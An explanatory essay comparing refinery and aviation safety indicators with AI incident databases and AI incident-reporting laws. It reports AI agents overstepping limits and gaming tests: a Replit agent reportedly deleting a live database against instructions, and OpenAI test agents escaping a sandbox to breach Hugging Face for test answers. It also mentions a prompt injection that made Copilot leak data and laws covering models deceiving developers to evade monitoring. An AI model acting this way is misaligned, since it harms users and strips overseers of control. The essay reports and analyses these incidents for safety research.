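# AI incident databases and near-miss reporting as lagging safety indicators

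## Lagging indicators, near misses and loss of containment in industry

In safety engineering, a lagging indicator counts failures or harms, such as deaths, injuries or chemical spills, after they occur. A leading indicator, such as the share of alarms that technicians tested on schedule, measures the condition of safeguards before a failure occurs. Near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, fall somewhere between the two. Oil refining and aviation have long used all three, because their worst accidents are too rare for accident counts to guide safety management. The people who run AI incident databases, and those who propose near-miss reporting for AI, borrowed these ideas hoping to learn something about the risk of large failures from records of small ones.

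### The injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the crew pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower for more than three hours and let none out. The level indicator showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a backup alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into the overhead pipe, the pressure opened three relief valves, and the overflow filled a drum whose stack vented straight into the air instead of to a flare. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling diesel pickup probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum, and injured another 180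 people.

The refinery had been doing well on the measure BP's managers watched most closely, the recordable injury rate, which is the number of work injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. In July 2004 the site reported a "best ever" rate to a visiting BP executive. Three workers died there that year, but BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as any other injury. A BP vice-president for safety said that the company's refining executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rates had improved. OSHA, the workplace regulator, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on plants with high rates, and the CSB found that this drew attention away from rare, catastrophic accidents.

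Injury rates consist mostly of falls, cuts and strains, which handrails and gloves prevent. Engineers call this personal safety and distinguish it from process safety, which relies on working level gauges, sound pipes and adequate relief systems to prevent explosions. A company can improve its personal safety while neglecting process safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had read improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". The panel added that other companies had done the same.

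BP did have records that suggested otherwise. Between 2002 and 2004, the refinery's yearly count of loss-of-containment incidents, in which material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it, rose from 399 to 607. Some of that rise may reflect better record-keeping, since the Baker Panel noted that BP stepped up its monitoring and reporting of such losses from 2001 to 2003. But the refinery's mechanical availability, the time its equipment was fit to run, also worsened over the same years, until it ranked last among 29 Gulf Coast refineries. Mechanical availability does not depend on whether people report leaks, so its decline makes a real increase in leaks much more credible.

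### What refineries count now

The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to lead the writing of a standard set of process safety indicators. API published it in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. The CSB had wanted regulators, environmental groups and community representatives on the drafting committee. Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) records that none took part, but the CSB still accepted the standard.

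RP 754 sorts events and measurements into four tiers. The top two count losses of primary containment, which API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines as "an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material from primary containment". Primary containment is the tank, pipe, vessel, truck or rail car designed to keep the material in. "Any material" includes steam, hot water and compressed air. A spill that a surrounding dike catches completely is still a loss of primary containment, because the dike is only secondary containment. A discharge through a relief valve is also a loss of primary containment, even when the valve works as designed, because the release is unplanned.

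A loss of primary containment is classed as Tier 1 if its consequences are severe and Tier 2 if they are less severe. Meeting any one of a tier's criteria is enough to place a release in that tier. The figures below come from the 2021 third edition of the standard. API (2026) has since published a fourth edition that adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation and changes how companies assess releases that do not ignite.

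| Criterion (third edition) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a worker | Death, or an injury that keeps the worker off work | Any other recordable injury |
| Direct cost of fire or explosion | $100,000 or more | $2,500 or more |
| Flammable gas released outdoors within an hour, without igniting | 500 kg or more | 50 kg or more |
| Most toxic class of inhalable material, same conditions | 5 kg or more | 0.5 kg or more |

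A release also counts as Tier 1 if officials order the surrounding community to evacuate or shelter indoors, even as a precaution.

The last two rows of the table require no injury or damage. Once half a tonne of flammable gas has escaped, the harm depends on the wind, sources of ignition and who is nearby, which have little to do with the condition of the pipe that leaked. At Texas City, the stack involved in the release that killed 15 people had already let out flammable material in eight serious releases in earlier years. A count of deaths would have missed all eight and registered nothing until the fatal release, when a truck was idling nearby. Counting releases would have recorded them and given managers more events to work with, which matters a good deal when the accident they fear may happen once in decades.

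To compare plants of different sizes, companies turn the count into a rate by dividing it by exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could occur. API uses hours worked:

rate = (number of Tier 1 events ÷ total work hours) × 200,000

The 200,000 is the yearly total for 100 people working 2,000 hours each. Suppose a refinery's 2,000 employees and contractors work 4 million hours in a year, and the refinery has three Tier 1 events. Its rate is 3 ÷ 4,000,000 × 200,000 = 0.15. A building project that added a million hours would lower the rate to 0.12 without making the refinery any safer, so the standard excludes the hours of major construction projects. API presents hours as a compromise, saying that companies already have the data and that measures such as the plant's throughput struck a worse balance between availability, relevance to harm and breadth of use.

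Small counts also fluctuate by chance. If this refinery's true average stayed at three events a year, and the events were independent of one another, the count would still range from one to five in about 87% of years, giving a rate of 0.05 to 0.25. A fall from 0.20 to 0.10 would quite possibly be due to chance rather than safer operation.

The count can also fall because the standard's definitions change. The 2016 edition raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire and explosion damage from $25,000 to $100,000, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017), so a $50,000 fire that hurt nobody could drop out of the tier. The 2021 edition moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting moderate ones as Tier 2 events. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineering body, publishes companion guidance to the standard. Its *Process Safety Metrics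 Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) warns that the 2021 change may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of corrosive material released. Anyone comparing years has to recount the old events under the new rules.

API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016) places "Challenges to Safety Systems" in Tier 3, below the tiers for releases. Tier 3 covers cases where a process strayed outside its safe limits or a protective device had to act, but no serious release followed. At Texas City, in the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The operators did not report these warning signs, and the managers did not look for them in the computer records.

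Tier 4 measures operating discipline and the management system by tracking whether staff finish inspections, training and repairs when they are due. Texas City aimed to close 90% of its process safety action items on time. It closed 95% on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the rate had dropped since 2003, when BP took the measure out of its bonus formula. Outsiders mostly see the lagging indicators in Tiers 1 and 2, which companies can publish. Under the standard, Tiers 3 and 4 are intended for internal use because their indicators differ from plant to plant.

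### How aviation collects near misses

Many near misses leave no trace except in the memory of the person who made the mistake, so a count of them depends on whether people dare to report them. At BP's Texas City refinery, many people did not. A refinery planning document written eight days before the explosion listed among its key risks that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Three of the eight earlier stack releases were not recorded in any BP database.

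US aviation has worked on this problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach six weeks before and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots and controllers were reluctant to report their errors to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which knows aviation but has no power to punish anyone in it, to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

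Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can file reports. The reporter describes the event on a form and puts a name and contact details on a separate identification strip. NASA's analysts read the report, and if it describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They may telephone the reporter to fill in gaps. Then they date-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy, remove or generalize names, dates and other details that could identify anyone, and add the report to a public database. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names still attached.

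The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing and comes with a limited safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties for those who report promptly and candidly. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the report itself in enforcement. The FAA may still learn of the same event from radar or another witness and find that the pilot broke a rule. That finding goes on the pilot's record, but the agency waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within 10 days of the event or of becoming aware of the violation. The waiver does not apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or revealed that the pilot was not competent or qualified, or if the FAA had found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

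This design encourages candour but makes the reports unreliable as statistics. NASA warns that the number of reports on a topic does not show how common the problem is. People file when they know about the scheme, when they fear that somebody saw them, or when a hazard is in the news. A jump in reports might mean more danger in the air or more trust in NASA, and the count alone does not show which. The reports are useful for their narratives, which would have let TWA's pilots know about the ridge.

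### Whether near misses share causes with disasters

Much near-miss reporting rests on the assumption that small and large events have the same causes. This idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle. Small events do outnumber large ones almost everywhere, but it is harder to accept that the two share causes and that a company that reduces the small ones will therefore reduce the large ones too.

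The evidence behind the ratio is thin. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich's original files no longer exist, so nobody can check the figures. Direct comparisons of minor and fatal accidents have given little support to the common-cause claim. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen, in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), found that in Finnish construction the two rates moved in opposite directions between 1977 and 1991. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths.

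These results are strong evidence against treating a low number of minor events as a sign of safety. So is the Texas City refinery, which had a record-low injury rate before the explosion. The results do not prove that having more incidents makes an airline safer. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can decide an airline's rank, and the airlines with the most recorded incidents may be the ones that report most honestly.

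Defenders of near-miss reporting reasonably reply that the triangle holds, if it holds at all, within one kind of hazard. Heinrich himself wrote about accidents of the same kind. The safety scientist Andrew Hale argued in *Conditions of Occurrence of Major and Minor Accidents* (2002) that a minor event carries information about a major one only if both could belong to the same sequence of failures. An overfilled distillation tower that drains safely is therefore very informative about the risk of an explosion, because most of the steps leading to one have already happened, while a sprained ankle in the car park is irrelevant to that risk. On this view, a plant should sort its near misses by what could have escaped and how many safeguards were left, and should stop counting minor personal injuries together with process failures.

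The CSB cites CCPS guidance that near misses and similar warning signs foreshadow almost all serious accidents. This seems right, but it supports weaker predictions than people sometimes infer, because investigators start from the accident and look backwards, and the same warning signs also appear at plants that never explode. At Texas City, operators repeatedly filled the tower above its gauge's range for years before the explosion. Sorted near misses can show which safeguard is failing, but they give very little idea of when the others will fail at the same time.

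### Hopkins's objection

The CSB classed near misses as lagging indicators, which is odd if they are so useful as warnings. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written several books on industrial disasters, addressed this kind of confusion in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009). He compared the Baker Panel's report with a 2006 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive and found that the terms "leading" and "lagging" had no consistent meaning across the two.

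Relief valves show why leading and lagging indicators can be hard to separate. The share of valves tested on time is clearly a leading indicator, and how often valves failed when needed is a lagging one. The share of valves that failed on the test bench fits either label, because it counts failures that have already happened but also checks a safeguard before any accident. CCPS has since conceded that the standard's lower tiers have a similar problem, with no defined line between leading and lagging indicators, and that the distinction depends partly on how a company classifies its near misses.

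Hopkins concluded that the labels matter little, and that a measure should show how well the controls on a particular hazard are working and count events that happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A refinery with 607 leaks in a year can learn from its leak rate, but one with two leaks has to count something more frequent, such as valves that fail their tests.

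## AI incidents and what the public databases count

Public records of AI incidents rely mostly on the news. Companies seldom announce when their AI systems fail, and AI has no standard comparable to the one that defines what refineries should include when they count their own leaks. The two best-known records are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile by hand, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to sort the news.

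### The AI Incident Database

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) argued that AI developers kept repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. The new database was modeled on aviation's accident records and the numbered list of software vulnerabilities used by security engineers in every industry. A company about to launch automatic translation, for example, could search for "translate" and learn that a social network's software had once mistranslated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest.

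McGregor's definition of an AI incident covered any case where an AI system caused harm outside the laboratory or came very close to doing so. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the current editor's guide, which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" lets editors add an event before anyone has proved what the AI system did. The threshold for severity is also low, and each incident adds one to the count however serious it is. In November 2026 the newest entries on the AI Incident Database's home page included a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and hurt nobody, and a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

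Anyone can submit a link, usually to a news article. Editors then decide whether it describes an incident and, if so, whether that incident is already recorded. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of them. Most contributors told the editors that they send in what they come across in their reading, though some run keyword searches. The count therefore depends a good deal on what these contributors read.

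Each submitted document is a report, and all the reports about one event share an incident number. Incident 3, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, had 18 reports in 2021. McGregor treated the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest, so the number of incidents is a better guide to how often AI systems fail.

The database held 77 incidents in early 2021. By March 2026 it had 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026), which took the figures from an MIT project that re-labels the entries. A copy downloaded on July 27, 2026 contained 1,597 incidents. In mid-November the highest incident number on the home page was 1828, which is slightly higher than the total because some numbers have no incident in the downloadable copy.

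Growth has also sped up. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly summary on the database's blog, listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Editors assigned at least 210 more in the following three and a half months.

These are the dates on which editors added incidents, and the harm often began much earlier. The Taiwanese scam, for example, began in 2022. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged this database with the OECD's and with a third, hand-curated one, AIAAIC. Where they knew both dates, the date in the record was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after in a quarter of cases. A chart of incidents by the year they happened will therefore show too few for recent years until editors catch up.

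### The OECD monitor

The OECD separates harm from the possibility of harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
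- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. It therefore classes as hazards some near misses that the AI Incident Database counts as incidents. The EU's legal term, "serious incident", is narrower than either use of "incident" and covers only grave harm that has happened.

The monitor starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". About 1,000 events a day carry AI-related tags. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label becomes the label of the event. Another model uses three of the articles to write a summary and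 fill in details such as the country and the type of harm. Software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and the model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Some of the details come from the OECD's 2025 common reporting framework, which lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that the OECD intends the framework as a benchmark for different countries and industries. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly under the framework. Until that is available, the monitor can fill in only what journalists have written, and journalists rarely know much about a system's design or safeguards.

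The OECD acknowledges that the monitor's entries probably cover only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards, and that it does not verify the articles. It collects articles about an event for four days, and warns that later ones are likely to be recorded as a separate event. In November 2024 it replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it has been re-labelling the earlier entries since. Comparing entries across that date needs the same care as comparing refinery spills across two editions of the industry standard.

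The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of 2026, and by early December it listed about 19,660 of the two combined. Many of the hazards are unlike a refinery's near misses. The entries for December 5 include a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI and an investor's warning about human extinction. No safeguard failed in either case, and a count that includes such entries will rise whenever prominent people publicly express concern about AI.

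Other recent entries show how hard it is to sort events. A fall in the price of Bitcoin on December 4 appears twice, under slightly different titles. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated pictures. The monitor labelled this an incident, although its entry describes the harm as "narrowly averted". That sounds more like a hazard under the OECD's own definitions.

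### The same harm in two databases

Suppose a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the family sues six months later, and the company settles a year after that. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally file all the coverage under one number. The OECD's software might make three entries, because articles about the lawsuit and the settlement would appear long after the four-day window had closed, and only the comparison of summaries could group them with the earlier coverage. Something similar happened in December 2026, when the OECD monitor created a new entry for the European Commission's plan to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from test environments. The companies had reported the escapes earlier.

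Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to search the entries, then inspected the matches themselves.

| Matching entries | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
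| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Most of the OECD's 77 matches were either repeated coverage of the same deaths and lawsuits or composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of a particular event. The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but its 12 matches for 2025 included three composite stories and three reports of safety tests. One of the composites covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers used software to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described. The estimated total for this database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from two composites.

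Both databases show a threefold rise after cleaning. That is more reassuring than the raw figures, but a rise from one case to three could easily be chance, and the databases are not independent because they draw on much the same newspapers.

### From a count to a rate

Even a perfectly cleaned count would leave open whether AI systems had become more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

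observed count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded

For chatbots, exposure could be the number of conversations, just as a refinery uses hours worked. Safety depends mainly on the middle term, and neither database measures the other two terms.

In a hypothetical example, people use a system 100 million times in the first year, and one use in 100,000 causes an incident. The press reports a tenth of the 1,000 resulting incidents, so the database records 100. In the second year, use triples to 300 million and the database records 200 incidents.

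| Second year | Recorded | Chance of being recorded | Actual incidents | Incidents per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage unchanged | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 0.67 |
| Press coverage halves | 200 | 5% | 4,000 | 1.33 |

If recorded incidents double while use triples, the database alone can't show whether incidents per use rose or fell. The rate fell by a third if the database recorded the same share of incidents throughout, but rose by a third if that share halved.

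Refineries can calculate incident rates much more easily, because they know how many hours their staff worked and a standard requires them to count every release above a threshold. AI companies know how much people use their systems but publish little of that data. The OECD shows incidents as a share of all AI news and reports that the share has fallen, but more coverage of product launches would lower the share without making AI any safer.

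Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate two figures that incident counts leave out for chatbots and self-harm: how many such conversations take place, and how often the chatbot responds badly. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results on how often its models responded badly to such conversations. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots, and assumed that other companies' users and models behave like OpenAI's. By their estimate, such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to 33%, in a period when raw matches in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold.

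The fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own test results, which improved sharply after August 2025. If companion apps popular with teenagers did not improve similarly, the estimate is too optimistic where it matters most. The estimate also measures bad responses, while the databases mostly record deaths and lawsuits, and the two may not rise and fall together. The researchers acknowledged much of this uncertainty. Their simulation gave a 59% weight to growing use with a falling rate of harm, 10% to both rising, and 32% to no clear answer. They tried the same method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that the public data could not support any classification.

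Trends in incident databases can mislead because coverage changes. Mengesha and colleagues defend their own method by arguing that bias matters less when it stays constant. This is correct as arithmetic, since a database that always misses 90% of incidents will still show whether they double. But by their account, the press favours new and dramatic events, so a kind of failure may get less coverage as it becomes common, which is when a safety regulator would most want to see it in the figures.

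### Which failures get recorded

Before an incident appears in either database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. A chatbot that insults an American user who posts the exchange online goes through all these steps within a day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices it.

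The companies involved could fill some of the gaps, but they rarely do so in public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found too little reporting by AI developers and users. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether incidents in the AI Incident Database appear in listed companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies, most of them to Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, and searched each company's filings for the 12 months after each incident.

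Four of the 307 incidents appeared in the filings as identifiable events. Three more appeared only through a related lawsuit or investigation. For 278, the company had written about the same type of technology or harm in general terms, and for 22 it had written nothing relevant. Companies tended to mention an incident when it had cost them money or brought formal legal trouble. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its Cruise robotaxi business. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 of the incidents they had marked as undisclosed and found no disclosures they had missed. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly found, in a larger sample, that companies had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents in their filings.

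The companies did not necessarily break the law. US securities rules require them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one wrong answer from a chatbot is trivial to a company of Alphabet's size. But researchers would need a second, independent list of incidents to help estimate how many the press had missed, and company filings cannot serve as that list. Researchers also cannot use the study to estimate how many incidents go unrecorded, because it started from those already in the database.

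Recorded incidents often lack an explanation as well. The AI Incident Database offers several optional classification schemes, including one for technical causes such as insufficient training data. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in these fields inconsistently and that most reports contain only basic facts such as the date, the organisation and the people harmed. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole database. They also note that nobody has agreed whether a recurring fault, or one model that harms many people in many places, counts as one incident or thousands. The process industry settled this question by writing thresholds.

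### Preventing repeats

Supporters can fairly answer that most of this criticism overlooks what the databases are for. McGregor wanted to stop companies from repeating known failures, and a single well-described case is enough for that. NASA's aviation reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is either, but pilots still learn from them. McGregor, Mengesha and colleagues have since warned in their classification paper that raw counts don't separate how dangerous a system is from how widely it is used and how much publicity it gets.

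The reply works better for the AI Incident Database than for the OECD monitor. The OECD created its monitor to inform policy and expects it to "show risk patterns" over time. Even McGregor's 2021 paper mentioned researchers who might want to know how the rate of incidents involving policing was changing. If the goal is prevention, omitting causes is a more serious defect than omitting incidents. An engineer who reads that a chatbot gave dangerous advice learns what to test for, but needs to know which safeguard failed to fix it.

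In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information for AI agents, which use software tools to act on a user's behalf. They gathered 602 candidate records from 17 types of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. Each record has fields for who or what acted, how much autonomy the agent had, which tools it could use, how the trouble started and what happened to any safeguard. The curators mark a field as unknown when the sources lack the information.

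The registry also separates harm that occurred from harm that was only shown to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything, and the registry records this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because no customer is known to have been harmed.

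Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, but Kumar and colleagues warn against reading that percentage as a measure of risk. Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker and in 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed responsibly, so the overall percentage mostly reflects how many of each kind the curators found. Comparing harm rates by level of autonomy has the same problem. In the 336 records where a generative AI agent itself acted, harm occurred in 8% of cases involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents, but the records on autonomous agents include far more real-world failures and attacks, and fewer laboratory demonstrations.

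The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests cover. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. All the cases involve an attacker, and they cover three of the twelve parts of an agent system in which the registry records failures. An agent could pass them all and still be prone to the kind of failure that reportedly destroyed the Replit database, which happened without an attacker.

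## Serious incidents and the legal duty to report them

AI companies know about many failures that never reach the press, and some governments now require them to report the worst. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had such a requirement for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws. The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, one for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

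### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. They must report every serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

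- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

These are close to the OECD's four kinds of harm, but most of them have to be serious.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody died. It is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of people's legal protections across several member states. The first report may be incomplete because these deadlines leave little time to find a cause. The provider must then investigate, and tell the authorities before changing the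 system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by August 2, 2025. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) followed in September and was open for comment until November 7. It is unclear whether a final version exists. The draft presents the duty partly as an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns. It also gives "indirectly" a broad meaning. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis that harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it.

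The draft sets a higher threshold for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. According to another law firm, A&O Shearman, companies must report only those that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, such as credit scoring that excludes residents of certain areas. The public databases tend to miss such cases, but the software's supplier could find the pattern in its data, so Article 73 might fill one of the databases' worst gaps.

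Adding up the national reports could still give an inaccurate count. A failure that causes harm in five countries must be reported in all five, so the total could include it five times. The total would also omit deaths and injuries involving AI in medical devices, which are reported through the EU's older system for devices. For AI in these devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's example of the incorrect medical analysis might therefore never appear in the AI Act's count.

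### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems (Chapter III, sections 1 to 3), according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). These rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

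Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover. But the postponement does cover the first section of Chapter III, including Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. On the most natural reading, Article 73 binds no providers until Article 6 applies, so an absence of reports before December 2027 would not be evidence about safety either way.

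Reports should also increase for some years afterwards, even if the systems get no worse. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, as long as their design does not change significantly. As companies replace or redesign these older systems, the duty to report will cover more of the systems in use.

### General-purpose models

The other duty, in Article 55(1)(c), has applied since August 2025, with a longer transition for models that were already on the market. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026, and the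 law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes the vague phrase "without undue delay" more specific. The Code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. In Commitment 9, signatories promise to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. The Code's time limits start when the company learns that its model was involved.

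| Type of incident | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, companies also update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days.

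### The American state laws

The state laws set a higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". All three define these incidents identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model with the same result, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. California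 allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York allows 72 hours. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Beyond these laws, companies largely decide what to disclose. In September 2026 OpenAI promised its own disclosure framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

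### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as autonomous agents with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the source for most of the dates below, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June 27 alert.

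| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; staff trace it to the agents and let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes its tests |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
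| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has breached its systems |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads to a wider investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement, having notified Hugging Face |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

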